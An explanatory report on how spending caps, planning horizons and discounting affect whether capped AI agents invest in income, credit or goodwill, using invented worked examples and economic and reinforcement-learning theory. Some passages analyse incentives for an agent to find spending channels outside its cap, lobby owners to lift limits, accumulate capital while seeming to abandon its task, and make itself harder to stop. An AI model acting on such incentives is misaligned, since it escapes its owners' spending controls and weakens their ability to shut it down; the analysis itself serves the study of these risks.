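# Planning horizons and whether agents under a spending cap invest in earning or accumulating resources

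## What do spending cap, planning horizon and investment mean here?

A spending cap is a limit on what an agent may spend through one channel, whether per purchase, per period or per task. AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of actions toward a goal, often have such caps because they can buy things and call paid models for hours unsupervised. A planning horizon is the number of future steps whose results affect what the agent does now. The horizon matters when an agent reaches its cap, because the agent can either work within the cap or put effort into something the cap does not count and collect the proceeds later.

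An investment here is any exchange in which an agent gives up resources or output now for income, credit or influence later. Suppose a company gives an agent ninety days to turn scanned building permits into a searchable catalogue, with an allowance of $20 a day for model calls. That is enough to finish about 100 records a day (all figures are invented). The agent could stop cataloguing for five days to build a paid service, such as one that answers builders' questions about the permits already in the catalogue. It would finish 500 fewer records during those five days. If the service then earns $4 a day and the agent may spend that money, it can finish 20 more records on each remaining day.

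Revenue streams like this exist on a small scale. *AI Agents as On-Chain Micro-Startups*, by build or die, describes a platform where each agent pays for its own model calls from a wallet and can earn money by selling web services to other agents or people, who pay per call. As of April 2026, the platform's eight highest-spending public agents had spent a total of $51.73 over 3,268 wake cycles, or about 1.6 cents per cycle. These figures cover only spending, so they don't show whether any agent earns enough to cover its costs. In February 2026, Bankless reported on the Automaton, an open-source agent template from a project named Conway. The agent is designed to shut down if it doesn't earn enough to keep running.

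The permit agent could also build creditworthiness by repeatedly borrowing a little and repaying on time, paying interest now for a larger credit limit later. ETHGlobal's *Credex Protocol* (2026) presents a hackathon prototype that raises agents' credit limits as they repay. Floe's *Agent Working Capital* instead lends against collateral, offering agents up to 95% of what they deposit in USDC, a digital token pegged to the dollar. An agent that deposits $10,000 can borrow up to $9,500, so the loan by itself adds nothing to its means. In an announcement that FF News carried, the company Bank of Bots claims to have given an AI agent a loan, a credit score and its own credit line.

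The agent could also build goodwill with people who hold budgets. It might spend a day writing a careful progress report for the manager who sets its allowance, or doing favours for a neighbouring team with money to spare. It would get through 100 fewer records, but might receive a higher allowance or a payment from someone else. Much of this is ordinary good work, and the manager may well want the report. It counts as an investment only because the agent gives up output now for spending power later.

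An uncapped channel is a source of resources that the cap does not count, such as income, credit or other people's budgets. When does a capped agent benefit from investing in one? And does myopia prevent the investment, so that an agent whose choices ignore everything beyond the current step or a short task would not build the service? The answer to the first question depends partly on what the cap counts, which varies considerably from one cap to another.

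### The caps in use in 2026

The narrowest cap applies to a single purchase. Fireblocks, which holds digital money for companies, lets a company reject any agent payment above a set amount, and suggests 1 USDC or less where the agent buys small web services. Because the agent can buy repeatedly, Fireblocks pairs this cap with an hourly or daily limit on total spending. It enforces both on its own systems, so neither the agent nor an intruder on the agent's computer can switch them off.

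Other caps cover a single run, or session of work. Docker's *Budget* lets a developer limit a run's dollars, working time or tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. A sample configuration allows 50 cents, 100,000 tokens and ten minutes, and the run stops at whichever limit it reaches first. Sub-agents share the same budget, so an agent can't multiply it by splitting the work among helpers. Anthropic's *Session budgets* convert tokens, web searches ($10 per thousand) and running time ($0.08 an hour) into dollars at list prices. LiteLLM's *Agent Iteration Budgets* also limit the number of model calls, and AWS's *Create a payment session* combines a maximum spend with an expiry time, $100 and sixty minutes in one example. Docker and Anthropic check the total between steps, so the step in progress can push a run over its cap. A spending controller that OpenAI published avoids this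 by setting aside the highest possible cost before each request.

Period caps reset at fixed times. Under Redpanda's *Set Up Budgets*, each agent has a daily, weekly or monthly limit on model spending, and the tally returns to zero when the period ends, at midnight UTC for a daily limit. Unused allowance does not carry over. If the permit agent has a daily cap of $20 and spends only $15 on Monday, it has $20 on Tuesday, not $25. It cannot save Monday's last $5, but it can spend it on the paid service, which will still be there on Tuesday. Fireblocks' advice to refill a vault periodically to a fixed working balance has much the same effect, since any money the agent leaves in the vault only makes the next refill smaller.

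Some budgets are guidance rather than caps. Anthropic's *Task budgets* give the model a running countdown of tokens so that it can pace its work and finish in an orderly way, but Anthropic describes the budget as a soft hint, and the model may exceed it.

Each of these caps also leaves something out. When Docker has no price for a model, it shows a warning but adds nothing to the dollar total. Redpanda records a call at $0 when the user's own subscription covers it. Fireblocks and AWS limit payments, so an agent can still use unlimited working time unless a second cap covers it. But the permit agent's allowance pays for its model calls, so five days on the service use up five days of allowance.

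A more basic difference is whether a cap covers only the allowance or all spending, including earned money. A Fireblocks vault with no further rules has an allowance cap, because the agent can spend up to the balance and a customer's payment into the vault raises it. Circle, the company behind USDC, offers agent wallets that cap all spending. It limits the total USDC and EURC (a euro token) that the wallet moves through Circle per transaction, day, week and month, with a default of 100 USDC a month and no stated exception for earnings. An agent that takes in 500 USDC in a month under the default can still send out only 100. This is a plausible case, because Circle promotes these wallets for agents that sell services to one another. A company can also combine the two kinds by adding a daily ceiling to a Fireblocks vault, in which case income raises the balance but not how much the agent can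 spend each day. The permit agent's $4 a day therefore buys extra records under an allowance cap but may buy none under a cap on all spending, which changes its incentive to earn.

Per-run budgets like Docker's and Anthropic's are harder to classify. Earning income does not extend the run, but an agent with its own money might buy computing from a supplier whose charges don't count toward the budget.

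People can lift most of these limits, so an agent's influence with those people has some value. Fireblocks can hold a large payment until a human approves it. A session under Anthropic's budget pauses at the cap and resumes if someone raises it. Docker ends the run without offering to continue, and a person has to edit the configuration file to allow more. Fireblocks recommends two approvers for any change to the rules, which makes influence over one of them less useful.

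### Horizon, discount factor and episode

Whether the permit agent gains from its service depends on how its objective treats the later days. The standard vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which an agent learns from numerical rewards. The agent acts in steps, receives a reward after each, and tries to make some total of the rewards as large as possible. That total is the return. The textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* gives its simplest form as

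G_t = R_{t+1} + R_{t+2} + … + R_T,

where R is the reward at each step and T is the final step. The stretch that ends at T is an episode. Afterwards the environment resets, and the next episode begins independently of how the last one ended. If a step is a day and a record is one unit of reward, a ninety-day episode includes everything the service will ever contribute to the task. In a one-day episode the agent sees only the 100 records it loses by working on the service.

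Episodes, sessions and budget periods are all stretches of time that end with a reset, but they are different things. For example, Redpanda's daily tally can reset to zero ninety times within one episode. The theory also assumes a reset between episodes, but a deployed agent's bank balance may not reset then.

Instead of a sharp end, a designer can let the weight of later results fade. The discount factor γ is a number from 0 to 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. Samiei, Precup and Masset (2026), in *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, write the discounted return as

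G_t = R_{t+1} + γR_{t+2} + γ²R_{t+3} + …

If γ is 0.9 per day, a record that arrives ten days later counts for 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35 of a record now, and one that arrives thirty days later counts for about 0.04. The agent values an endless stream of one record a day as much as ten records now, because 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. The effective horizon is 1/(1 − γ), here ten steps. Samiei and colleagues tested values of γ from 0.5 (two steps) through 0.875 (eight) and 0.969 (about 32) to 0.998 (about 512). With γ = 1 the horizon has no limit. The effective horizon is a rough measure, because with γ = 0.9 about 35% of the total weight lies beyond the tenth step, whereas an agent with a fixed planning horizon of ten steps gives those later results no weight.

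The length of time that a given γ covers depends on how long a step is. If the permit agent makes 1,000 model calls a day and each call is a step, γ = 0.9 gives an effective horizon of ten calls, or perhaps a quarter of an hour. An effective horizon of ten days would need γ = 0.9999. γ can also be read as the probability that the agent survives each step. An agent with a 10% chance of shutdown every day can expect ten days of operation, so it has reason to discount at 0.9 per day even if it is perfectly patient.

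Two small examples from Samiei and colleagues show how γ changes a choice. In the first, the agent chooses between 10 now and 200 after four further steps, which is worth 200γ⁴. It prefers the later reward once γ passes about 0.47. In the second, the choice is between 10 now and a path that pays nothing, then pays 50, then takes 50 away, which is worth 50γ − 50γ². The agent prefers that path only when γ is between roughly 0.28 and 0.72. A very impatient agent does not wait for the 50, and a very patient one gives nearly full weight to the loss that follows it. So a longer horizon can make a delayed gain less attractive if a loss, such as a repayment, follows it.

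A myopic agent chooses by results within the current step or a short episode and gives later results no weight; γ = 0 is the one-step version. Researchers also use the word more loosely. *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (2026) compared a planner that gives credit for gaining information with one that counts only reward, in tasks where it helps to make several observations before committing to an answer. Each such observation is a small investment because it uses a step now and helps later. At γ = 0.99, the information-seeking planner's success rate was 7 percentage points higher on a diagnosis task and 22 points higher on a bandit task, in which the agent must find out which option gives the highest reward. At γ = 0.9, the two planners behaved identically, and the paper describes both as "effectively myopic". Both still gave later results some weight, but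 the returns from observing came too late for an effective horizon of ten steps.

### Valuing later results and foreseeing them

All of this concerns how much weight an agent gives later results, which is separate from how far ahead it can compute. The word "short-sighted" covers both. Two versions of the permit agent might fail to build the service for different reasons. The first has γ close to 1 but cannot work out that builders would pay for answers. The second forecasts the income correctly to the last day, but its γ is 0.5 per day, so income a week away hardly counts. A better forecast would lead the first version to invest but would not change what the second does.

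Planning further ahead takes much more computation because the number of possible sequences multiplies with each step. With ten options at each step, there are 100,000 possible sequences of five steps and ten billion of ten. *Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (2023) defines a task's effective planning window as the shortest lookahead at which a planner still chooses optimally, and its bound on the experience needed for learning grows exponentially with that window. (The "effective horizon" in the title is a different quantity, which measures how hard a task is to learn. Here the phrase always means 1/(1 − γ).) Errors also multiply as a planner looks further ahead. *HaM-World* (2026) varied only the number of steps a planner looked ahead on four simulated control tasks, and the best setting for each task was between 6 and 14 steps. Looking 20 steps ahead took more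 than three times as much computation as the planner's usual six, and performance was 8.8% to 85.8% lower on three of the four tasks. The planner's objective was the same throughout, but looking further ahead meant relying on worse predictions.

An agent can make up for short lookahead with a learned estimate of what a situation is worth. The planner in *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds up rewards over a few steps, plus an estimate of the long-term value of the situation it would reach. In a navigation test, a version that looked nine steps ahead learned faster than one that looked five ahead, but both ended up performing equally well. The permit agent could likewise avoid simulating ninety days if it had learned from experience roughly what a working service is worth.

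In practice the two properties are hard to tell apart, partly because designers sometimes use one to compensate for the other. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) discusses planners that use a smaller γ than the one by which their designers judge the results. Jiang and colleagues found in 2015 that an intermediate γ works best when the planner's model of the world is imperfect, and that the best value rises as the model improves. Designers of such a system choose a low γ because they distrust long forecasts, and they may still care just as much about distant results. An agent with poor foresight can still have reason to accumulate resources. If it gives weight to day 80 but cannot tell which plan will succeed by then, money and credit are attractive because they would help with most of the plans it might need.

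## When does a spending cap make it worthwhile to earn more?

The permit agent gives up 500 records to build its service, and whether that is a good trade depends on what it could do with the money the service brings in. Economists measure this with a shadow price, which is the amount by which the best achievable result rises when a limit loosens by one unit. For a spending cap it is the marginal value of a spendable credit, written λ. (A credit here means one unit of allowance, such as a dollar, and not a loan.)

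Suppose an agent that spends x credits a day produces 20√x units of output a day. The square root represents diminishing returns, because the agent buys the most productive things first. With a cap of 100 credits a day, it produces 200 units, and one more credit would add about 1 unit. With a cap of 25, it produces 100 units, and one more credit would add about 2. This added output, λ, is about 10/√x, so cutting the cap to a quarter doubles λ while halving total output.

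λ is also the Lagrange multiplier on the cap. The method of Lagrange multipliers replaces a fixed limit with a price on whatever the limit restricts. If B is the cap, the agent chooses x to maximise

L = 20√x + λ(B − x).

The agent now loses λ units of output for every credit it spends, so it keeps spending until the last credit adds exactly λ units, which happens where 10/√x = λ. It therefore spends exactly B when λ = 10/√B, which is 1 at a cap of 100 and 2 at a cap of 25. The textbook appendix *Lagrangian Methods for Constrained Optimization* proves that, where the method works, this value of λ equals the rate at which the best result rises with the budget. The agent should therefore be willing to give up as much as λ units of output to raise its cap by one credit.

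A tighter cap raises λ, the value of an extra dollar, only where returns diminish. In the appendix's example, a planner divides a budget B among several uses, and a use that receives x is worth w log x, where w is its weight. Here λ is the sum of the weights divided by B, so halving the budget doubles λ. For the permit agent, each dollar pays for five records whether the cap is $20 a day or $5, so λ stays at five records per dollar.

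### Paying with money and paying with time

An investment can use up credits, working time or both. Let m be the credits it costs today, h the hours it takes, and w the output that the agent could have produced in one of those hours by doing something else. (This w has nothing to do with the weights above.) Let b_t be the extra income that the agent may spend on day t. A small investment is worth making if

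λ₀m + wh < Σ γ^t λ_t b_t,

where the sum runs over the days within the agent's planning horizon. The left side is the output the agent loses today, λ₀ for each credit and w for each hour. On the right, income of b_t credits adds about λ_t b_t units of output on day t, which γ^t then discounts.

If the cap is equally tight every day, λ has the same value throughout and both sides can be divided by it:

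m + wh/λ < Σ γ^t b_t.

λ has disappeared from the money cost. A tight cap makes the income more valuable, but it makes the credits spent on the investment more valuable by the same factor, so the agent has no more reason to invest than before. The time cost, however, shrinks as λ rises. A tighter cap therefore favours investments that the agent can pay for with something the cap does not count.

For example, an investment might take 10 hours of work that could produce 2 units of output an hour elsewhere, and bring in 2 credits a day from the next day on. The agent gives up 20 units of output to make it. At λ = 1, the income is worth 2 units a day, so an agent that does not discount breaks even after 10 days. At λ = 2, the income is worth 4 units a day and the agent breaks even after 5. If the same income cost 20 credits and took no time, the agent would break even after 10 days in both cases.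 With discounting, λ can also determine whether the agent invests at all. If γ = 0.9 per day, the income, continued forever, is worth 18 units at λ = 1, less than the 20 given up, and 36 units at λ = 2.

The permit agent pays for its working time out of its allowance, so its five days on the service cost it $100. At $4 a day, it recovers that in 25 days under any daily cap. Another agent might run on a computer that its owner has already paid for, with a cap only on purchases. If that agent has used up its allowance by noon and can do nothing useful without buying more, its afternoon hours have w = 0, so any later income justifies spending them on a way to earn.

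The cancellation also holds only for investments that are small compared with the cap. If the agent pays the 20 credits out of a single day's allowance, its output that day falls from 200 units to about 179 at a cap of 100, and from 100 to about 45 at a cap of 25. The drop is larger under the tighter cap because the agent has to give up its most productive purchases as well as its marginal ones. The exact break-even time is 11 days under the looser cap and 15 days under the tighter one. So a tight daily cap discourages large investments that cost money, even though it encourages those that take only time.

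An agent gives up less output to invest if its budget covers the whole task. If it has 500 credits to use as it likes over twenty days, instead of 25 credits a day, it can cover the 20 credits by spending one credit less each day. That reduces total output by about 40 units, compared with 55 under the daily cap. But the income then has to arrive before the task ends, unless the agent's objective gives some weight to what happens afterwards.

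Large investments are harder to judge because they change λ itself. Economists met this problem in the 1950s and 1960s when they studied capital rationing, in which a firm has more good projects than money and cannot borrow. Frey, in *Equivalent Mathematical Programming Models of Pure Capital Rationing*, credits Hirshleifer with observing that the discount rate that would identify the best projects is unknown until one has found the best plan. Baumol and Quandt showed that writing the problem as a mathematical programme does not remove this circularity. A capped agent can therefore use the condition above only to judge small changes to a plan it already has. To judge a large investment, it has to compare its total output with and without the investment.

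Firms seem to price rationed money above its market cost. *Capital Rationing and Organizational Slack in Capital Budgeting* treats it as established that the minimum return firms say they require of a project is often higher than the market interest rate. This would be expected if funding one project meant giving up another good one. But the paper attributes the pattern to asymmetric information, in which people within the firm know different things and have different aims, so the high thresholds are not clear evidence of a high λ.

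### When the cap is tighter on some days than on others

When λ varies over time, it no longer cancels from the money cost, and an agent that trusts a promise of more money soon has reason to wait for it. Suppose an agent knows its owner will raise its cap from 25 to 100 in a few days, and a credit is worth 2 units of output today but 1 unit after the increase. Even if the agent does not discount at all, an investment whose income arrives after the increase must return two credits for each credit spent now to break even. Investments of time also break even later. The ten-hour project does so after 5 days if the cap stays at 25, after 6 if the increase comes after the fourth day of income, and after 10 if it comes before the first.

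An expected cut has the opposite effect. If the cap is about to fall from 100 to 25, each credit will be worth twice as much after the cut as it is now, so an investment that returns only half the credits the agent puts in still breaks even.

The differences can be much larger than this. *The use of shadow prices in capital rationing problem* solves a well-known example from Lorie and Savage, in which a firm chooses among nine projects with a budget of 50 in one period and 20 in the next. An extra unit of budget adds 0.1364 to the total value of the chosen projects in the first period and 1.8636 in the second, almost 14 times as much. These values already include discounting, so a small side investment that took one unit from the first budget and returned only 0.08 to the second would increase the total value, even though it lost 92% of the money. Someone who saw a capped agent make such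 an investment might reasonably suspect a mistake, or a motive other than its task, when the agent was only moving money to a period where it would add more value.

When the agent can choose how much to invest, its choice changes λ. In *Treating the Future Equally*, Cai and Nitta study a household that divides its output each period between consumption and investment and weights all periods equally. On the best plan, λ in one period equals λ in the next multiplied by the return on the last unit invested. If λ in the current period were higher than this, the household should consume more now, and if it were lower, the household should invest more.

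The same rule applies to the agent with a cap of 100 credits a day. Suppose it looks two days ahead without discounting and can turn each credit it sets aside today into 1.2 spendable credits tomorrow. With no investment, λ is 1 on both days. The agent does best by setting aside about 17 credits, which leaves about 83 to spend today and 120 tomorrow. λ is then about 1.10 today and 0.91 tomorrow, a ratio of 1.2. Total output rises from 400 units to just under 402. This gain is less than half a percent, despite the 20% overnight return, because the agent can collect the return only once and extra credits are worth less on a day when it already has plenty.

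An agent that looked only one day ahead would set nothing aside, and its λ today would stay at 1. Cai and Nitta make the same point about their household, where λ at each date changes with the length of the planning horizon. The cap alone therefore doesn't determine λ. Two agents with the same task and cap can put different values on a credit today because one has found a way to use it that benefits it tomorrow.

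Seelenfreund (1967), in *Criteria for Investment Selection*, asked how much an investor with rationed funds needs to know about later opportunities. In his model, the investor puts money into projects that pay out over several periods, reinvests the proceeds and tries to maximise its wealth at a final date. If the best available rate of return is the same in every period and the final date is far enough away, the investor should choose a project with the highest rate of return now. Seelenfreund calls this policy myopic because the investor does not need to forecast the details of later projects. This report uses the word differently, since Seelenfreund's investor cares a great deal about the distant future.

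The rule can fail when better opportunities are coming. To illustrate Seelenfreund's argument with invented numbers, suppose an agent can invest 100 credits at 20% a period and receive 144 after two periods, or invest them at 15% and receive 115 after one. If a 30% opportunity will open up in the second period, the agent should take the 15% return, because it can reinvest the 115 and finish with 149.5. An agent whose tools improve quickly may therefore gain more from early income than from a larger total that arrives later.

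### Caps that remove the reason to earn

In all of these examples, the agent is allowed to spend what it earns. Under a cap on all spending, like the one on Circle's agent wallets, b_t is zero, and the investment is a pure loss if the agent can spend only through the capped account. The agent may still gain if a supplier accepts payment through an account that the cap does not cover, or if its owner is impressed by the earnings and raises the limit. Such a cap therefore shifts the agent's incentive from earning money to finding another way to spend it or persuading someone to change the limit.

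Many agents have both a limited balance and a spending ceiling, as with a Fireblocks vault that has a daily ceiling. *Lagrangian Methods for Constrained Optimization* gives each limit its own multiplier, which is zero if that limit does not constrain the agent. Suppose the owner supplies 60 credits a day and sets a ceiling of 100. The balance constrains the agent, and an extra credit of income is worth about 1.3 units of output. Once the agent earns 40 credits a day, it reaches the ceiling, and further income is worth nothing as long as the ceiling stays in place. The agent therefore has a reason to earn only up to a known amount, so an owner could use this arrangement to let it support itself without letting it grow.

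A cap on single purchases limits how much the agent can spend in one transaction but not how much it can spend in total. It therefore favours assets that the agent can pay for in small amounts. If the agent has plenty of money, such a cap gives it no reason to earn more, because a larger balance would not let it make a larger purchase.

Some caps are too high to affect the agent's choices. If only 80 credits' worth of scans arrive each day, an agent with a cap of 100 can process all of them, and λ is zero. The agent gains nothing from more income unless it expects the workload to grow or the allowance to shrink.

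A goal that the agent can finish within its cap has a similar effect. At 100 records a day, the permit agent can catalogue 9,000 permits in its ninety days. If the archive holds 8,000 and only finishing by the deadline counts, the agent finishes on day 80 without building the service, and extra income adds nothing. But if its objective rewards finishing early, the service is useful again, because after five days of building it the agent would process 120 records a day and finish on day 72. Uncertainty also restores some of the incentive to earn more. If the agent sees a one-in-ten chance that the scans will be harder than expected, it has some reason to build up a reserve, even though it will probably never need it.

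λ is no longer a reliable guide when the archive holds 10,000 permits. Without the service, the agent is 1,000 records short at the deadline, and with it the agent finishes on day 89. If an almost complete catalogue is worth nothing, one extra dollar gains nothing, because the agent would still fall far short. λ is therefore zero, and the service fails the condition for small investments even though the agent needs it to finish on time. According to the appendix, the method works only if, on a graph of the best achievable result against the budget, a straight line can touch the curve at the current budget without crossing it anywhere else. An all-or-nothing goal gives a step instead of a curve, so the method doesn't apply and the agent again has to compare whole plans.

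Finally, if the agent can exceed its cap, it should obtain credits in another way only if that takes less time, effort or money than exceeding the cap. Suppose the agent pauses at its cap and the owner grants every reasonable request for more within an hour. The agent shouldn't then spend days building a source of income to get the same money, however much output another credit would bring. A quick and predictable way to request more money thus weakens the incentive to earn it independently, although it also gives the agent more reason to care what whoever approves the requests thinks of it.

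### Allowances that expire

When a cap resets and unused budget doesn't carry over, as with Redpanda's monthly limit on model spending, the agent has a reason to invest even if it has more than it needs. Suppose again that only 80 credits' worth of scans arrive on a day with a cap of 100. The other 20 credits will expire at midnight if the agent doesn't invest them, so λ₀ is zero for them and the agent can invest them without reducing its output.

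The agent might use the 20 credits to write code, prepare answers to likely customer questions, or buy a data set, if the cap allows purchases. If the result saves or earns even 10 credits on a later day when money is short, the agent is better off. It would have done better to keep the 20 credits if it could have carried them over to that day. Because unused credits expire, an investment can be worthwhile even if it returns less than it cost. To have a reason to invest, the agent only needs to give some weight to later days and have somewhere to put the surplus, even if it has no wish to accumulate resources for their own sake.

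Government departments face the same incentive, because many of their budgets lapse at the end of the fiscal year. In *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending*, Liebman and Mahoney (2017) found that US federal procurement spending in the last week of the year was 4.9 times the weekly average for the rest of the year. Year-end information technology projects also had substantially lower quality ratings.

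Both results fit the idea that λ₀ falls as the deadline approaches. An agency that can't predict the year's needs has good reason to hold some money back, and if no emergency comes, it funds projects it would have rejected in the spring. But quality could also fall because people in a hurry choose suppliers and write contracts badly, even when the project is sound. Officials may also fear that unspent money will lead to a smaller budget next year, a motive that a software agent has only if its owner sets allowances in the same way. The study is good evidence that expiry changes what human organisations buy, but it didn't measure how strongly a language-model agent would react to a spending counter that resets at midnight.

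Liebman and Mahoney also analysed what the government would gain by letting agencies roll unused funds over into the next year. Rollover would remove an AI agent's reason to put leftover credits into poor investments, but it would also make the cap less effective. An agent with a daily cap of $20 that saved $5 a day for sixty days could spend $320 on the sixty-first, and the cap exists partly to prevent spending that much in a day. The owner could limit how much the agent may carry over, say to two days' allowance. The agent could then keep a small reserve for a busy day, and anything above the limit would again be worth investing before midnight.

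## How long must the horizon be before an investment pays?

Suppose an agent can pay 10 credits on day 0 for a project that brings in 2 credits a day from day 4 onwards. The agent may spend the income, and a credit buys the same amount of output every day, so λ cancels and the agent can compare the project's cost and income directly in credits.

An agent that plans over T days without discounting counts the results of days 0 to T − 1. It receives T − 4 payments in that time, so the project pays if

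2(T − 4) > 10,

which means that T must be more than 9. At exactly 9 days the agent gets its 10 credits back and nothing more. The break-even horizon, the shortest horizon at which an investment returns what it cost, is therefore 9 days. Over thirty days the project would bring in 52 credits, but an agent with a seven-day horizon counts only 6 of them and declines.

A project that costs c credits and returns r credits a day from day d breaks even at d + c/r days. The permit agent's service takes 30 days to break even, five to build it and 25 to make up the 500 lost records.

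If the agent has no end date but discounts, the income is worth 2γ⁴ + 2γ⁵ + 2γ⁶ + …, and the project pays if

2γ⁴/(1 − γ) > 10.

This requires γ to be above about 0.88, which is an effective horizon of a little over 8 days. An agent with a fixed horizon needs 9 days, which is close, but the difference grows as the income is delayed. If the income started on day 10, the fixed horizon would have to be 15 days and the effective horizon only about 12, because a discounting agent gives some weight to income however far off it is.

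If an agent has both a deadline T and a discount factor γ, the project is worth 2(γ⁴ − γ^T)/(1 − γ), and the break-even horizon lengthens as γ falls.

| Discount factor per day | Break-even horizon |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9 days |
| 0.95 | 12 days |
| 0.9 | 18 days |
| 0.89 | 22 days |
| 0.88 | none |

At γ = 0.88, even endless income from the project is worth just under 10 credits, so the project doesn't pay under any deadline. The same endless income is worth 13.1 credits at γ = 0.9, 32.6 at 0.95 and 192 at 0.99. In *Self-Sovereign Agent*, Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use a similar condition to define a self-funding agent, requiring its expected revenue over a chosen horizon to at least equal its operating costs over that horizon.

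### The chance of being stopped

The agent may be shut down before day 4. A 10% chance of shutdown each day has the same effect as discounting by a factor of 0.9 per day, so an agent that also discounts by γ weights day t's income by (0.9γ)^t.

With γ = 0.95 and no risk, the project is worth 32.6 credits and the agent invests. With the 10% risk, the combined factor is 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855, the project is worth only 7.4 credits, and the agent declines. The agent would invest at a daily risk of up to about 7.4%, or up to 12% if it didn't discount.

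*Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) describes how to replace discounting with such a risk by adding a final state, which the agent has a fixed probability of entering at each step and never leaves. An impatient agent and a patient one that expects to be stopped can therefore make the same choices. Someone who saw an agent decline the project couldn't tell which kind it was, but a credible promise to keep the agent running would change only the patient agent's choice.

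*Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019) points out that an agent behaves more like a myopic one as the risk of shutdown rises. An owner could shorten an agent's horizon without changing its objective by making shutdowns frequent and unpredictable. This works only if the agent knows about the risk and shutdown ends everything it values. If the project would keep funding the same task under a replacement agent, and the agent cares about the task rather than its own part in it, the risk gives it no reason to discount future rewards.

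The agent could also invest in reducing the risk. If the agent with γ = 0.95 could cut its daily risk from 10% to 5%, a project it should otherwise decline would become worthwhile, with a value of 13.6 credits. Such an agent may therefore benefit from making itself harder to stop, or more useful to the person who decides whether to stop it, before it builds any source of income.

All of this assumes the agent knows the risk. Suppose instead that an agent that doesn't discount thinks the daily risk is equally likely to be 5% or 25%. If the risk were known to be 15%, the average of the two, the project would be worth 7.0 credits. But the project is worth 32.6 credits at 5% and 2.5 at 25%, so its expected value is 17.6 and the agent should invest. Uncertainty about the risk favours the investment here because most of the value comes from the 5% case, in which the agent is likely to survive longer.

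Uncertainty about the risk also changes the shape of the discounting. An agent that is still running after ten days can be about 91% confident that the risk is the lower one, so each further day of delay reduces the weight of a result by a smaller proportion than the day before. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* derives this pattern, called hyperbolic discounting, for an agent whose beliefs about the risk follow a gamma distribution, a common curve for unknown positive quantities. The weights fall quickly at first and then ever more slowly. A single value of γ can't describe such an agent, because its daily discount rate may be higher over the next week than a year from now.

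### Reinvesting the returns

So far the agent has spent its income on its task, but it could instead invest it in further projects. Suppose each unit of capital yields *a* units per day, and the agent can turn each unit of yield into either output or more capital. It wants to produce as much output as possible by a deadline and doesn't discount later output.

Consider one unit of yield with s days left. As output, it adds 1 to the total. As capital, it yields a units a day for the remaining s days, which the agent can turn into as units of output. The agent should therefore reinvest if as > 1, or

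s > 1/a.

Reinvesting is even more worthwhile earlier in the task, because the agent can also reinvest the new capital's yield. The best plan is therefore to reinvest everything until 1/a days before the deadline and then only produce. With a = 0.2, the agent switches 5 days before the deadline, and an agent that starts with less than 5 days never invests.

The 10-credit project has the same rate of return, 2 credits a day on 10 credits invested, but its income starts four days late. If every new unit of capital had that delay, the switch would come 9 days before the end, which is the project's break-even horizon. Reinvesting the income doesn't shorten that horizon, because the reinvested income would need another 9 days to pay off.

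With a = 0.2 and a thirty-day task, the best plan is for the agent to produce nothing for the first 25 days and all its output in the last five. During those 25 days, its capital grows about 148-fold if it compounds continuously. An owner who checked on day 20 might be alarmed, because an agent following this plan would look the same as one that had abandoned the task to accumulate capital.

Discounting makes the agent switch from investing to producing earlier, about 5.8 days before the end at γ = 0.95 and 7.1 days at γ = 0.9. If γ is below about 0.82, the agent never invests, whatever the deadline. If γ is above 0.82 and there is no deadline, the agent has no best plan, because it could always do better by reinvesting for one more day before it starts producing. An agent that followed this reasoning would never produce anything. Real investments rarely keep such a high return at every scale,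 but the example shows why a patient agent with a linear objective needs a deadline or some limit on growth.

The sudden switch depends on each unit of output being worth as much as the last. Economists usually assume diminishing returns, which make investment change gradually. Cai and Nitta (2008), in *Limit of the Solutions for the Finite Horizon Problems*, add a discount factor β to their earlier model of consumption and investment. Capital k produces output k^α, and consuming c is worth ln c. With no end date, the planner does best by investing a share αβ of output in every period. If α is 0.5, the share is 45% at β = 0.9, 25% at β = 0.5 and 5% at β = 0.1. Even the very impatient planner invests a little, because the first unit of capital is extremely productive.

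In their formula for a fixed deadline, the share of output invested also falls gradually as the deadline approaches. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.9, the planner invests nothing in the last period, 31% of output in the period before it and 39% in the one before that. With more periods left, the share quickly approaches 45%.

Diminishing returns to consumption are enough to produce this pattern, even if returns to capital are constant. *Optimal longevity of a dynasty* (Nakano and Nishimura, 2026) includes a case in which output is proportional to capital, as in the reinvestment example, but the value of consumption is logarithmic. Without discounting, the planner consumes one tenth of output when ten periods remain and half when two remain. Capital wears out completely each period in this model, so much of the output that isn't consumed only replaces worn-out capital. If each unit of capital produces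 1.2 units of output, the paper's formula implies that the stock grows only while more than six periods remain, counting the current one. This is close to the point at which the all-or-nothing agent stops investing, but the planner reduces the share of output invested gradually.

The pattern that fits a capped agent depends on what the agent does with its credits. The permit agent gets five records for every dollar and should invest everything or nothing. An agent that produces 20√x units from x credits should usually spread its spending over time, and a shorter horizon reduces its investment without eliminating it. A small investment is therefore poor evidence of a long horizon.

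### Scoring what is left at the end

In these models, anything the agent still owns after the last day has no value. Texas A&M University's *A quick introduction to Optimal Control* (2023) gives the general rule that if nothing restricts how much of an asset the agent ends with, an extra unit of it is worth zero at the end. This is why the reinvesting agent eventually stops investing. An objective can change that by including a terminal value, which is credit for the assets the agent still holds when the horizon ends.

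Suppose the objective gives the agent v credits for still owning the 10-credit project at the end. An agent with a horizon of at least 4 days should invest if

2(T − 4) + v > 10.

An agent with a five-day horizon buys the project only if v is more than 8. An agent with a one-day horizon counts none of the income, but it still buys if v is more than 10. If the owner values assets at cost, v is 10 and the one-day agent is indifferent. If the owner values them at any more than cost, it invests.

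Scoring an agent on revenue alone has a similar effect. With a five-day horizon, the agent counts the 2 credits that arrive on day 4 but not the 10 it spends, so it buys the project and loses 8 credits.

Terminal value also delays the switch from investing to producing. If each unit of capital left at the deadline counts as q units of output, the agent should reinvest until (1 − q)/a days before the deadline. When a = 0.2, raising q from 0 to 0.5 moves the switch from 5 days before the deadline to 2.5. When q = 1, the agent reinvests until the deadline and produces nothing, however short its horizon.

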